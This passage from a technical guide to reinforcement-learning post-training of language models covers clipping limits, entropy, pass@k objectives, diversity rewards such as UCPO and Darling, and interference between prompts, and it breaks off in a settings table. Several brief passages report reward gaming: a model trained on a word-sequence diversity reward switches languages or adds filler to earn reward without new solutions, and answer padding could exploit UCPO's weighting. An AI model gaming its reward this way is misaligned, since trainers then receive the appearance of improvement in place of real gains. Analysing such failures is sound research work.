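For PPO or GRPO, it helps to start by logging how many tokens each limit clips and how probable those tokens were. Raising the upper limit will have little effect if it clips almost no tokens.

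If entropy falls quickly and pass@k on held-out problems falls with it, the first thing to try is raising ε_high from 0.2 to 0.28 while keeping ε_low at 0.2. If that isn't enough, reducing ε_low to between 0.12 and 0.15 stops penalties on rare tokens sooner. However, some of those tokens are real mistakes, and they will stay in the model's answers for longer.

If entropy rises while held-out accuracy and pass@k stay flat, the trainer can bring ε_high back towards 0.2, or raise ε_low slightly so that updates can lower the probability of penalized tokens further. Changing one limit at a time is better, because both affect entropy and the effects of changing them together are hard to separate. The limits also need rechecking whenever the number of updates per batch changes. Extra updates make entropy fall faster at the default limits, but Jin and colleagues found that they made entropy rise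 faster with clip-higher.

Changing the clipping limits has no effect when training is fully on-policy, with one update per batch on rollouts from the current model, because no token reaches a limit. Entropy can still collapse, and the trainer has to change something else to prevent it, such as the weight on easy prompts, the choice of problems, or which tokens contribute to the update. Clip-Cov does the last of these by leaving out a few tokens.

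If the logs show clipped tokens in a run like this, the likely cause is numerical error. MiniMax-M1 reports that the programs used for generation and training gave different probabilities for the same tokens, with a correlation of only about 0.9. Computing the model's output layer at higher precision raised the correlation to about 0.99. When w compares the two programs' probabilities, as in GLM-5's training, such a mismatch can push tokens past a clipping limit before the model has changed, and widening the limit would only hide the error.

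## Rewarding correct solutions for differing from one another

Pass@k training depends only on the success probability p, so it treats two models alike if each answers the question about the divisors of 360 correctly half the time. The first might factorise 360 in every correct answer, while the second spreads its correct answers evenly over five methods. To favour the second model, a trainer has to reward correct solutions for differing from one another, which requires a way to decide whether two solutions differ.

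### When the number of methods matters

The extra methods can protect against total failure when the problem changes. Suppose a new version of the problem makes one of the five methods fail, with each equally likely to fail. The first model keeps p = 0.5 four times in five and otherwise drops to zero, while the second always has p = 0.4. Average pass@1 is 40% for both, but average pass@8 is 80% for the first and 98% for the second.

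Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on altered problems in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small neural networks to follow instructions such as "go to the red ball" in a grid of rooms, then started them in different rooms. On the simplest task, the network succeeded in 30.2% of single attempts before reinforcement learning, 21.1% after PPO, 41.3% after a simpler policy-gradient method and 60.6% after training that also rewarded variety. This last method also collected extra attempts from intermediate positions, so the reward for variety may not explain the whole gain. The result also may not carry over to language models.

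Variety also affects further training, because a model has to sample a correct answer before training can reinforce it. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted the distinct final answers that GRPO sampled for each training problem and compared them with equally many samples from the untrained model. On problems not yet solved, GRPO had produced fewer distinct answers. A group of wrong answers gives GRPO no reward signal, so they conclude that the narrowing spread from solved problems to unsolved ones. (The two sets of unsolved problems need not be the same, which could explain part of the gap.)

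A second method can also serve as a check. Someone who counts the divisors of 360 by factorising it as 2³ × 3² × 5, but forgets to add one to each exponent before multiplying, gets 6 and may well get 6 again on a second attempt. Listing the divisors in pairs can go wrong too, but not through that mistake, so an answer is more likely to be right if both methods give it than if factorising gives it twice.

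### Evening out probability among correct answers

GRPO gives every correct rollout in a group the same advantage, but the model samples common solutions more often, so they receive more of the updates. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that this can destroy variety even when the model starts with no preference among correct solutions. The paper's toy model chose among 20 outputs, three of them correct and equally likely at the start. In each of five GRPO runs, chance differences in sampling grew until one correct output dominated. The first correct output dominated in three runs, and the other two in one run each.

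Their method, UCPO, aims for a model that never gives a wrong answer and gives every correct answer equal probability. They justify this target partly by its worst case. If one of five equally likely solutions stops working, the model keeps 80% of its success probability, whereas a model that relies on a single solution could lose everything. The objective for one prompt is

$$\ln p - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q)$$

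Here q is the model's distribution over correct answers, u gives each correct answer the same probability, and KL measures the gap between them, which is zero only when they match. The setting τ controls the strength of the penalty. The first term is the log-likelihood that MaxRL maximises, but the training algorithm keeps GRPO's advantages and only redistributes them among the correct rollouts. If c rollouts are correct and GRPO would give each an advantage of A⁺, rollout i receives

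$$A_i = A^+\left[(1-\tau) + \tau\,c\,\frac{1/\pi(y_i)}{\sum_j 1/\pi(y_j)}\right]$$

where the sum runs over the correct rollouts. Suppose two of the eight rollouts on the divisors of 360 are correct and the model gives one of them four times the probability of the other. With τ = 0.2, the more probable answer's advantage falls from 1.73 to 1.52 and the other's rises to 1.94. The wrong answers keep −0.58.

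Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition problems, with eight rollouts per prompt. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| | Distilled 1.5B, pass@1 | Distilled 1.5B, pass@64 | Distilled 7B, pass@1 | Distilled 7B, pass@64 | Qwen2.5 7B, pass@1 | Qwen2.5 7B, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8 | 74.8 | 47.4 | 79.7 | 34.1 | 68.4 |
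| Pass@k training, as in Chen and colleagues | 35.1 | 77.9 | 42.7 | 79.9 | 28.8 | 71.1 |
| Entropy in the advantage, as in Cheng and colleagues | 40.1 | 75.5 | 46.4 | 83.1 | 32.1 | 72.4 |
| UCPO | 39.7 | 78.3 | 47.6 | 83.3 | 33.9 | 73.2 |

UCPO gained 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO in pass@64 and lost at most two points in pass@1. It also beat pass@k training on both measures with every model. However, pass@k training lost about five to seven points of pass@1 here, compared with 0.3 in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, so it may have been a weak baseline.

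The pass@64 scores are also noisy. The evaluation drew 64 answers per problem, which gives a single yes or no for each problem. The largest gain over GRPO, 13.3 points on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5 7B, amounts to four problems. The table doesn't show how much scores vary across training runs. τ = 0.2 was chosen because it gave the best pass@64 in a test on the 1.5B model that used four of the same benchmarks, which probably inflates that model's result. In that test, values from 0.1 to 0.4 beat GRPO in pass@64, while 0.5 did slightly worse.

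#### Probability as a test of difference

UCPO treats a correct answer as underrepresented if the model gives its exact text a low probability, and it has no separate judge of whether two solutions differ. The theory treats all solutions that use the same strategy as one outcome, but the formula for the advantages uses the probability of each individual text. A factorisation written in unusual words can therefore receive as much extra weight as a new method.

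Length distorts the measure further. If tokens have an average log-probability of −0.3, an answer of 450 tokens is about three million times less probable than one of 400. As written, the formula then gives almost all of the redistributed weight to the least probable correct answer, which will often be the longest. With four correct answers out of eight and τ = 0.2, that answer gets an advantage of 1.6 and the other three get 0.8 each. A small τ limits this effect, but a model could still get the extra weight by padding its answers.

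To check whether solutions became more varied, Lochab and colleagues measured the share of formulas in a correct answer that appear in no other correct answer to the same problem. The average share was 0.182 for GRPO, 0.187 for pass@k training and 0.215 for UCPO. Pass@k training scored barely higher than GRPO, as expected, because its objective ignores how a model reaches the answer. The measure is only a rough guide to differences in solution methods, because changing the notation also produces new formulas.

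UCPO needs no extra rollouts or models, and its training steps took about as long as GRPO's. But it has no effect when all eight rollouts are correct, because GRPO's advantages are then zero and there is nothing to redistribute.

### Teaching a second method on solved problems

In *ROAM-GRPO*, Duan and Thomson (2026) use exactly those fully solved groups. When all eight rollouts are correct, their method moves the prompt out of ordinary training and asks the model for another approach:

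1. It takes the correct answer of median length and places its first 300 characters in a new prompt under the heading "Method 1". The prompt then calls for a second, genuinely different method.
2. The model generates a batch of candidates, and the trainer discards those with a wrong final answer.
3. A larger model with 9 billion parameters checks each candidate's reasoning for errors. It also lists the main steps of the candidate and of the original answer, and rates how likely they are to be the same method, from 0 to 100.
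4. Among the sound candidates rated below 95, the trainer picks the one with the lowest rating. It then trains the model to imitate both that answer and the shortest ordinary correct answer, given only the original problem.

The second answer in the last step is there to stop the new method from replacing the old one.

Duan and Thomson trained Qwen3.5-2B on 1,000 of the hardest MATH problems. At step 6,000, pass@1 on 400 held-out MATH problems was 55.5%, compared with 69.7% for GRPO. On 400 harder problems from Omni-MATH, pass@1 was 14.4%, compared with 20.5% for GRPO. The best pass@16 during training was about the same for both methods, 89.8% against GRPO's 91.0% on MATH and 43.2% against 41.3% on Omni-MATH.

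A third run used plain GRPO for 5,000 steps before adding the second track. Its pass@16 on Omni-MATH peaked at 46.0%, the paper's main result. When each method's best checkpoint is compared, this model solved 38 problems that the GRPO model missed and missed 19 that the GRPO model solved. But each method had only one run, the checkpoints were chosen by their test scores, and pass@16 fluctuated after the peak. GRPO was the only baseline, so the experiment doesn't show whether pass@k training would have done as well.

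The loss in pass@1 is large enough to matter. It could come from imitating unfamiliar methods or from imitation itself. Training the model to imitate two ordinary correct answers would help distinguish these causes.

#### A model as judge

For the final evaluation, Duan and Thomson used a different, stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, to sort answers by method. This is a sound precaution because the trained model would share the training judge's mistakes. On MATH, the model trained with the second track from the start used 0.25 more methods per problem than GRPO among correct answers and 0.84 more among all answers. On Omni-MATH, the delayed version used 0.10 more among correct answers and 0.65 more among all answers. Most of the added methods therefore never led to a correct answer.

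One problem that only the delayed version solved also complicates the explanation. That version solved it in two of 16 attempts, using an argument from group theory. About half of GRPO's attempts also used group theory, but all of them went wrong, so the gain here came from carrying out the method correctly rather than discovering it.

A language model can recognise that two differently worded solutions use the same theorem, which comparing their words would not reveal. But the cutoff is lenient. The judge's instructions define 50 as unsure and 100 as certainly the same, yet a candidate rated 90 still counts as different if nothing better is available. A flawed proof with the right final answer also earns credit whenever the judge misses the flaw. Duan and Thomson report that two earlier methods, one based on text embeddings and one on rewards for individual tokens, mostly changed the style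 of answers, and that the second sometimes produced gibberish.

Every routed prompt requires another batch of answers, and candidates then need up to two judgements of up to several hundred tokens each. The comparison with GRPO uses equal numbers of training steps, so it does not account for this extra computation.

### Multiplying correctness by variety

A trainer can build variety into the reward instead of treating it as a separate stage. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Darling. A trained classifier predicts which rollouts in a group are equivalent. Darling then multiplies each rollout's reward by its diversity, which is the share of the other rollouts that differ from it. Finally, it subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

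Suppose six of the eight rollouts on the divisors of 360 are correct. Five of these factorise and one lists pairs, and the classifier marks the two wrong answers as different from everything else. Each factorisation differs from three of the other seven rollouts, so its reward is 3/7 = 0.43, while the list of pairs gets 1 and the wrong answers get 0. After subtracting the mean, the advantages are +0.04 for each factorisation, +0.61 for the list and −0.39 for each wrong answer. Without the diversity factor, the advantages would be +0.25 for every correct answer and −0.75 for every wrong one.

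Because Darling multiplies correctness by diversity, an unusual wrong answer earns nothing. A correct answer can still get a negative advantage. For example, if all eight rollouts are correct, seven by factorising and one by listing, each factorisation gets −0.11 and the list gets +0.75. Darling can therefore keep encouraging variety on a prompt that GRPO would skip.

For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained the classifier on pairs of solutions that a 70-billion-parameter model had labelled as equivalent or not. They also tried a cheaper test of difference, the share of four-word sequences that appear in no other rollout. These are averages over four competition benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base:

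| | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.3 | 50.2 |
| GRPO | 23.4 | 53.4 |
| Diversity measured by word sequences | 22.5 | 54.5 |
| Diversity measured by the classifier (Darling) | 26.9 | 61.0 |

Darling beat both GRPO and the base model at k = 128 on all four benchmarks. With a 14B model, it scored 1.9 points higher than GRPO in pass@1 and 10.2 points higher in pass@128. These gains are larger than UCPO's, but the two papers used different models and benchmarks.

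A model can easily exploit a weak test of difference. The model trained with the word-sequence reward often switched to another language or added remarks about how hard the problem was, which created new word sequences without a new solution. Its pass@1 ended up below GRPO's.

The classifier is harder to fool but may still make systematic errors, and an independent check needs a different judge. In a separate experiment on general chat prompts, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers on a benchmark called NoveltyBench from 5.28 to 2.08, while Darling raised it slightly to 5.49. But Darling's classifier was trained on the same human labels as the benchmark's classifier, so this score partly measures how well the model learned to earn its training reward. Separate tests of answer quality also favoured Darling.

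#### What the diversity factor does to hard prompts

Darling may also help for a reason unrelated to variety. Suppose the model has only one correct method for a prompt, and the classifier marks wrong answers as different from it. The diversity of a correct answer is then the share of the other rollouts that are wrong, which is 1 − p on average. Pass@2 training multiplies a prompt's gradient by the same factor, up to a constant. Darling therefore shifts training towards hard prompts much as pass@k training does, even when there is no variety to reward.

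Li and colleagues compared Darling with GRPO on mathematics but not with pass@k training, so their results cannot separate the two effects. Replacing the classifier with the observed failure rate would show how much the classifier adds.

Such a run would also need less compute. Eight rollouts give 28 pairs to compare, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. The classifier also has to be trained beforehand on labels from a larger model, and mathematics needed a different classifier from general chat.

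#### Sharing one score across a set

The polychromic objective of Hamid and colleagues also multiplies reward by diversity, but it scores a whole set of attempts at once. In their experiments, each set had four attempts, and its score was the average reward times the fraction of distinct attempts, or zero if all four were alike. They used fixed rules to decide whether attempts were distinct, such as whether they visited different rooms. Every attempt in a set received the same advantage.

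Multiplying the success rate by diversity lets a failed attempt earn credit for being different. Three successes by one method and a failure by another score 0.75 (success rate) × 0.5 (diversity) = 0.375, while four successes by one method score zero. Under pass@k, the credit a wrong answer receives from its group cancels out on average, but here it does not.

In a one-step problem with one right action and one wrong action, a policy that chooses the right action with probability x has an expected score of (x − x⁴)/2. This is highest at x = 0.63, so the best policy under this objective chooses the wrong action more than a third of the time. Darling avoids this because it scores each rollout separately and always gives wrong answers zero.

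In the grid worlds, the benefits outweighed this drawback. On the "go to" task, the polychromic method succeeded in 80.2% of attempts, compared with 46.2% for PPO and 73.0% for the simpler policy-gradient method. On most tasks, its pass@k matched or exceeded the pretrained network's at nearly every k, while the ordinary methods fell below the pretrained network at large k. The experiments included neither GRPO nor pass@k training. The method needs many attempts from the same intermediate state, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but adds rollouts.

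### Bonuses for rare final answers

Comparing final answers takes much less compute than comparing methods. Song and colleagues found that the untrained models gave fewer than 50 distinct final answers per problem on average, even after many samples, so a program can keep a count for each answer. The Nth time the model gives an answer to a problem during training, that rollout gets a bonus proportional to 1/√N, so the fourth gets half the bonus of the first and the hundredth gets a tenth.

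A model could collect this bonus by reasoning as usual and then giving a random number as its answer. To prevent that, the bonus changes only the probabilities of the reasoning tokens. Equivalent expressions count as the same answer, so rewriting 24 as 48/2 doesn't increase the bonus.

The plain bonus helped the models solve more training problems but did not reliably improve test scores. Song and colleagues suspect that it sent the models back to wrong answers too often, since one visit is enough to learn that an answer is wrong. Their improved version subtracts a constant from the bonus. If the constant is 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus until its fourth appearance and a penalty after that. The penalty also applies to common correct answers, so the method switches the bonus off when every rollout in the group is correct. A second version penalises answers that repeat within the current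 group, to encourage variety when people sample from the finished model.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B three times per setting. Both versions of the method beat GRPO on average at every k from 1 to 32, early in training and at the end, except for Qwen's early pass@1 with the constant-adjusted bonus. The main comparisons did not include pass@k training. The method adds little computation because it needs only stored counts and a symbolic comparison of answers.

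Correct solutions by different methods reach the same final answer, so the bonus cannot favour one over another. It mainly helps a model find correct answers to problems it has not yet solved, by getting it to try more candidates.

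## Choosing k and protecting single-answer accuracy

Pass@k training requires choosing a value for k, though it doesn't need a judge of whether two solutions differ. A larger k shifts training towards harder prompts and usually reduces single-answer accuracy somewhat. That accuracy still matters to many users, since k attempts take more time and money than one, and many tasks have no verifier to pick out the right attempt. The trainer also has to choose a learning rate, a starting model, and when to return to rewarding single answers.

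### How large k can be for n rollouts

The natural choice is to train with the same k that people will use, but this works only if k is well below the number of rollouts n. Walder and Karkhanis attribute the noise near k = n to the falling number of groups of k rollouts. That can't be the whole explanation, because with 16 rollouts the number of groups rises from 1,820 at k = 4 to 12,870 at k = 8.

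With the best-of-others baseline, a correct answer earns credit only in groups where all the other answers are wrong. A prompt therefore contributes only if it has at least one correct rollout and at least k − 1 wrong ones. With n = 16 rollouts, this means between one and nine must be correct when k = 8, and exactly one when k = 16.

The table shows the effect in the toy model with one adjustable parameter and 16 rollouts. Each value is the standard deviation of the gradient estimate divided by the true slope, so lower is better.

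| Success probability p | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 12 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 1.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 1.56 | 4.21 |

At p = 0.25, training with k = 16 requires averaging about 470 times as many batches as training with k = 4 to get an estimate equally precise relative to the slope. Keeping k at or below half of n avoids the most severe loss of precision and matches Zhang and colleagues' advice to sample at least 2k rollouts.

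### The learning rate

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mazes with k = 4, 8 and 16. All three runs eventually reached a fairly high reward, but those with larger k took longer. The explanation they give is that a larger k makes the advantages smaller. With 32 rollouts, their formula gives each correct answer these advantages:

| Correct rollouts out of 32 | GRPO | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
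|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.57 | 2.65 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.87 | 1.79 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1.73 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

Their remedy was to raise the learning rate. With k = 8, increasing it from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ and then to 4 × 10⁻⁶ made the reward begin rising sharply earlier each time. At the highest rate, pass@8 training was even faster than pass@4 training.

The slowdown may also come from advantages shrinking unevenly across prompts. AdamW would largely cancel a uniform shrinkage, because it divides each parameter's update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. But from k = 4 to k = 16, the advantage falls by a factor of 2.6 when one rollout is correct and by a factor of about 18 when eight are. With k = 16, the model therefore learns mainly from prompts with very few correct rollouts, which are scarce.

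A higher learning rate speeds up learning from these prompts, but it also amplifies the noise in their gradients. The tests covered only mazes, so on another task it is safer to double the rate and check held-out accuracy before raising it further.

### What a larger k costs in single answers

Walder and Karkhanis measured the trade-off on mathematics and programming with 16 rollouts per problem. For mathematics, they trained on the 12,000 training problems of the MATH collection and tested on its held-out ones. For programming, they trained on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. They then tested on HumanEval, the 164 problems first used to evaluate Codex. The table gives averages over three runs, in per cent, with standard errors between 0.5 and 1.1 points:

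| Training objective | Gemma 2 9B, MATH: pass@1 | pass@16 | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH: pass@1 | pass@16 | Gemma 2 9B, code: pass@1 | pass@16 | Llama 3.1 8B, code: pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 22.2 | 42.6 | 51.2 | 56.8 | 37.7 | 61.0 | 67.4 | 72.8 |
| k = 2 | 21.5 | 45.3 | 49.7 | 58.7 | 36.8 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 75.9 |
| k = 4 | 21.3 | 47.1 | 49.2 | 59.3 | 36.5 | 69.5 | 64.3 | 77.8 |
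| k = 8 | 20.7 | 48.4 | 48.6 | 61.9 | 35.8 | 71.9 | 63.6 | 79.3 |
| k = 16 (method of Tang and colleagues) | 19.5 | 44.8 | 48.2 | 58.6 | 34.4 | 66.4 | 62.8 | 75.5 |
| Entropy bonus | 20.9 | 44.0 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 35.9 | 65.3 | 63.9 | 74.3 |

The tradeoff was best for Gemma on code, where raising k from 1 to 8 lowered pass@1 by 2.0 points and raised pass@16 by 10.9 points. It was worst for Llama on code, where pass@1 fell by 3.8 points and pass@16 rose by 6.5. Moving from k = 1 to k = 2 already caused roughly half or more of the total loss in pass@1, but brought less than half of the gain in pass@16. A trainer willing to give up some pass@1 may therefore do better with k = 4 or 8 than with k = 2.

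Training with k = 16 on 16 rollouts gave about the same pass@16 as training with k = 2, and the lowest pass@1 in every column. The entropy bonus lowered pass@1 about as much as training with k = 8 did, but its gain in pass@16 was at most 40% as large.

In all four comparisons, training with k = 2, 4 or 8 gave a higher pass@2 than training with k = 1, so people who can check the answers benefit from the larger k even if they draw only two samples. With Gemma on code, for example, pass@2 was 42.0% after training with k = 1, 46.6% with k = 2 and 44.4% with k = 8.

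The pass@2 figures should be read with some caution. For a fixed model, each extra sample can add no more to pass@k than the one before it. For Llama trained on code with k = 1, the second sample added 0.07 points, so the third and fourth together could add at most 0.14, but the reported gain from pass@2 to pass@4 is 1.77. The scores for different k probably come from separate samples or checkpoints, so small differences between them mean little.

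### The starting point

Raising k from 1 to 8 lowered single-answer accuracy by more points where the model was more accurate to begin with. The drop was 1.6 points where ordinary training had reached 22%, 2.0 at 38%, 2.5 at 51% and 3.8 at 67%. As a share of the original accuracy, the losses were similar, between 5% and 7%.

Pass@k training raised pass@1 instead of lowering it on tasks where ordinary training had made little progress. The effect was clearest on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Chen and colleagues saw a smaller effect on Enigmata, a benchmark with 36 kinds of generated logic and number puzzles, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began at 4.7% and reached 12.9% with ordinary training and 17.9% with pass@k training.

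Counting the correct rollouts for each prompt before training shows which objective is suitable. If many prompts have one or two successes out of 16, pass@k training can make those successes more frequent. If most have more than eight, pass@k training will get little signal from them, and ordinary training is the better choice for single-answer accuracy. If nearly all have none, neither objective provides a useful signal, and training requires easier problems or a better starting model.

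Pass@k training can also follow single-sample training. Chen and colleagues report that adding this second stage raised a model's pass@k and maintained its pass@1.

### Returning to single-sample reward

With pass@8 training, the model nearly stops improving on a prompt long before it answers reliably in one try. Switching back to k = 1 later lets training keep raising the success probability.

Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 up to step 1,500 and k = 1 afterwards. They report that the final model had higher pass@k at every k above 1, with no loss of pass@1. Their evidence is learning curves from a single schedule, and they give no rule for choosing when to switch k on another task.

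Chen and colleagues tested the same order on more models, running a full stage of pass@k training followed by a stage of ordinary training. The table compares the results, in per cent, with those from either stage alone. The mathematics rows are averages over four competition benchmarks.

| | Ordinary only: pass@1 | pass@k | Pass@k only: pass@1 | pass@k | Both stages: pass@1 | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
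| Qwen2.5-7B, Enigmata puzzles | 12.9 | 21.3 | 17.9 | 29.8 | 30.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Enigmata puzzles | 45.2 | 56.0 | 44.5 | 57.4 | 46.8 | 57.9 |
| Seed1.5-VL-Small, questions with images | 63.7 | 78.9 | 63.0 | 80.0 | 64.4 | 80.7 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, mathematics | 21.2 | 48.7 | 20.9 | 52.9 | 24.2 | 52.2 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B, mathematics | 28.8 | 57.6 | 29.0 | 60.9 | 31.4 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.0 | 17.0 | 3.3 | 13.3 |

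Training in two stages gave the highest pass@1 in every row, but the gain varied widely. On the puzzles, it was 17.9 points over ordinary training for the 7B model and 1.6 points for the 32B model.

Much of the difference comes from the cryptography puzzles. On these, the 7B model reached 1.2% with ordinary training, 14.0% after the pass@k stage and 96.9% after both, while the 32B model reached 95.8% with ordinary training alone. The pass@k stage seems to have helped the smaller model learn a type of puzzle that the larger one could learn without it. Someone whose ordinary training is already making progress on most kinds of problem can expect a gain closer to 1.6 points than to 17.9.

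On mathematics, the second stage lost some of the pass@k gained in the first. With Llama 3.1 8B, pass@k fell from 17.0% to 13.3%, still above the 12.5% from ordinary training. Running both stages a second time on the distilled 1.5B model raised pass@1 from 24.2% to 25.7% and pass@k from 52.2% to 54.7%.

Chen and colleagues don't give step counts that would show whether the two-stage runs simply trained for longer. Pass@1 levelled off under ordinary training in their maze experiments, so extra steps alone might not have helped much there. An ordinary run with the same total number of steps would settle the question.

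#### Mixing the two rewards within a batch

A trainer can also avoid a fixed switching point by mixing the two sets of advantages. Chen and colleagues did this for each prompt according to its number of correct rollouts c:

$$A = \frac{c}{n}\,A_{\text{pass@}k} + \left(1-\frac{c}{n}\right)A_{\text{GRPO}}$$

For the eight rollouts on the divisors of 360, with two correct and k = 4, the mixture gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.43, close to GRPO's 1.73. If six were correct, each would get 0.14 instead of 0.58. The mixture therefore reinforces correct answers almost as strongly as GRPO on hard prompts, but much less on easy ones. On Enigmata, it beat plain pass@k training in both pass@1 and pass@8, and improved faster.

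Another version ranks problems by the average entropy of their rollouts, then uses ordinary advantages for the higher-entropy half and pass@k advantages for the lower-entropy half. It also beat both ordinary training and pass@k training. The results are early, but the per-prompt mixture is worth trying because it needs no extra rollouts and only one more line of code.

### How training on hard prompts can hurt the others

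On a single prompt, pass@1 and pass@k rise and fall together, since both increase with p, the probability that one sample is correct. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains how training for pass@k can still lower average pass@1. All prompts share the model's parameters, so an update that helps one prompt can hurt another. Pass@k training gives the most weight to hard prompts. If the updates for those prompts hurt many others, average pass@1 falls.

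One toy example has two prompts that look nearly identical to the model, one with the answer 0 and the other with the answer 1. The model usually answers 0, so it's right 86% of the time on the first prompt and 10% on the second. Almost any update that raises accuracy on one prompt lowers it on the other. Training for pass@10 gives the harder prompt a weight of 3.9 and the easier one a weight of about 0.0000002. One large training step raises average pass@10 from 83% to 95% and lowers average pass@1 from 48% to 46%.

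The earlier example of approaches A and B has the same structure. The best policy for pass@8 in that example solves only 52% of the prompts in one try, while always using A solves 75%. In such a case, pass@1 falls because the policy with the best pass@8 has a lower pass@1, not because the training run is flawed.

#### The condition for a conflict

To say when this happens, Barakat and colleagues give each prompt x an agreement score a(x). It is the inner product of that prompt's gradient ∇p(x) with the gradient of average pass@1. A positive score means that a small update for this prompt also raises the average, and a negative score means that it lowers it. The two objectives then relate as follows:

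$$\langle \nabla\,\text{pass@}k,\ \nabla\,\text{pass@}1\rangle = \mathbb{E}_x\left[k\,(1-p(x))^{k-1}\,a(x)\right]$$

If the right-hand side is negative, a small enough step along the pass@k gradient raises pass@k and lowers pass@1. The unweighted average of a(x) is the squared length of the pass@1 gradient, which can't be negative. A conflict therefore requires prompts with negative agreement whose success probabilities are low enough for the weights to make the average negative. If no pair of prompts interferes negatively, the objectives don't conflict at any k.

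A larger k makes a conflict more likely when the interfering prompts are also the hard ones. Suppose they make up a share q of all prompts, have success probabilities of at most ε and have agreement scores of −m or lower. Suppose all other prompts have success probabilities of at least δ, with δ above ε, and let G² be an upper limit on any agreement score. Barakat and colleagues prove that the gradients conflict whenever

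$$k > 1 + \ln\frac{(1-q)\,G^2}{q\,m}\;\Big/\;\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\delta}$$

With q = 0.1, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.5 and G² ten times m, the formula guarantees a conflict for k ≥ 9. A conflict can begin at a smaller k, because the proof assumes that every other prompt counteracts it as much as possible. The formula gives no guarantee if the two groups' success probabilities overlap, as they may in real data.

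#### Measurements on language models

Barakat and colleagues looked for such conflicts in two distilled reasoning models, using 2,000 MATH problems and 32 answers per problem. They kept only very hard and very easy problems and calculated gradients for the model's final hidden layer. For the Llama 8B model, 86 hard and 464 easy problems remained, and the average agreement score was +0.0028 with equal weights and −0.0011 with pass@32 weights. For the Qwen 7B model, only 29 of 656 problems were hard, but the average still fell from +0.030 to −0.27. Every other pair of difficulty cut-offs they tried on the Llama model also gave a conflict.

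These measurements are a stress test, as the paper acknowledges. They leave out problems of medium difficulty, which would still carry some weight at the smaller values of k used in training. The weights also correspond to k = 32, much larger than the 4 or 8 used in most of the experiments above.

On programming benchmarks, 5.6% of problem pairs in HumanEval interfered negatively for a 1.5B model, as did 23.3% of pairs in a 60-problem sample of MBPP for Llama 3.1 8B. The strongest interference in HumanEval was between two problems that the model solved every time. Part of that interference is probably sampling noise, because the true gradient of p is close to zero when p is close to 1. Even if the interference is real, it can't explain a pass@k conflict, because pass@k training gives both problems almost no weight.

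The training experiment is better evidence. Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five runs, each with 2,000 MATH problems and 500 steps. They trained only about 2.6 million added parameters and tested each checkpoint with 32 answers to each of 500 held-out problems. The last column is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and negative when they conflict.

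| Step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.07 | 83.80 | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.79 | 84.48 | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.19 | 85.01 | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.46 | 85.03 | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.67 | 85.45 | −0.25 |

Pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, each with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.49. The conflict appeared by the first checkpoint and became stronger as pass@1 fell, as the theory predicts.

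The experiment had no run with ordinary training and compared the trained model only with the starting model, so some of the drop in pass@1 could come from the training set-up rather than the objective. Interference remains the more likely explanation, because general damage to the model would probably have lowered pass@8 too. The experiment covers one small model, one benchmark and one value of k, and pass@1 might have recovered with longer training.

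### Why the reported losses differ

Chen and colleagues say that pass@k training doesn't compromise pass@1, which seems to contradict both Barakat and colleagues and the tables from Walder and Karkhanis. The claim is roughly right for Chen and colleagues' own experiments, where some models gained and the losses were small. With pass@k training alone, the 32B model scored 0.7 points lower on the puzzles than with ordinary training, and the Seed model scored 0.7 points lower on questions with images.

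The models' initial accuracy explains part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues' Qwen models began at 5% and 11% on Enigmata, so most of the possible gain in pass@1 lay in hard prompts, and both objectives rewarded improvement on those. Barakat and colleagues' model began at 70%, so much of the remaining gain in pass@1 lay in prompts that it already solved fairly often, to which pass@8 training gives almost no weight.

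The methods also weight prompts differently. Chen and colleagues scale their advantages as GRPO does, so hard prompts dominate the update less than they do under the plain pass@8 gradient, and prompts the model already solves fairly often contribute more. But scaling can't fully explain the differences in pass@1, because Lochab and colleagues used Chen and colleagues' method and still lost far more pass@1 than Jiang and colleagues did. Nobody has varied the starting accuracy and the scaling separately, so a trainer has to measure the drop in pass@1 on their own model.

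The experiments also provide little evidence about the largest models or about agents, which act over many steps. The largest model with a stated size had 32 billion parameters, and the tasks were puzzles, mathematics, short programs and questions about images. Chen and colleagues did their work at ByteDance Seed, and Seed1.5-VL-Small is an internal version of one of that company's models. A major developer has therefore tested the method on its own model, but the experiments don't show that it trained a released model this way.

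### Settings to start from

The table gives starting values based on the experiments above. They are meant for runs where the trainer can measure pass@1 and pass@k on held-out prompts during training.

| Situation | Setting to try first | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Users take one answer, and ordinary training is still improving pass@1 | k = 1 | Little reason to change, as the 32B model gained only 1.6 points from two stages |
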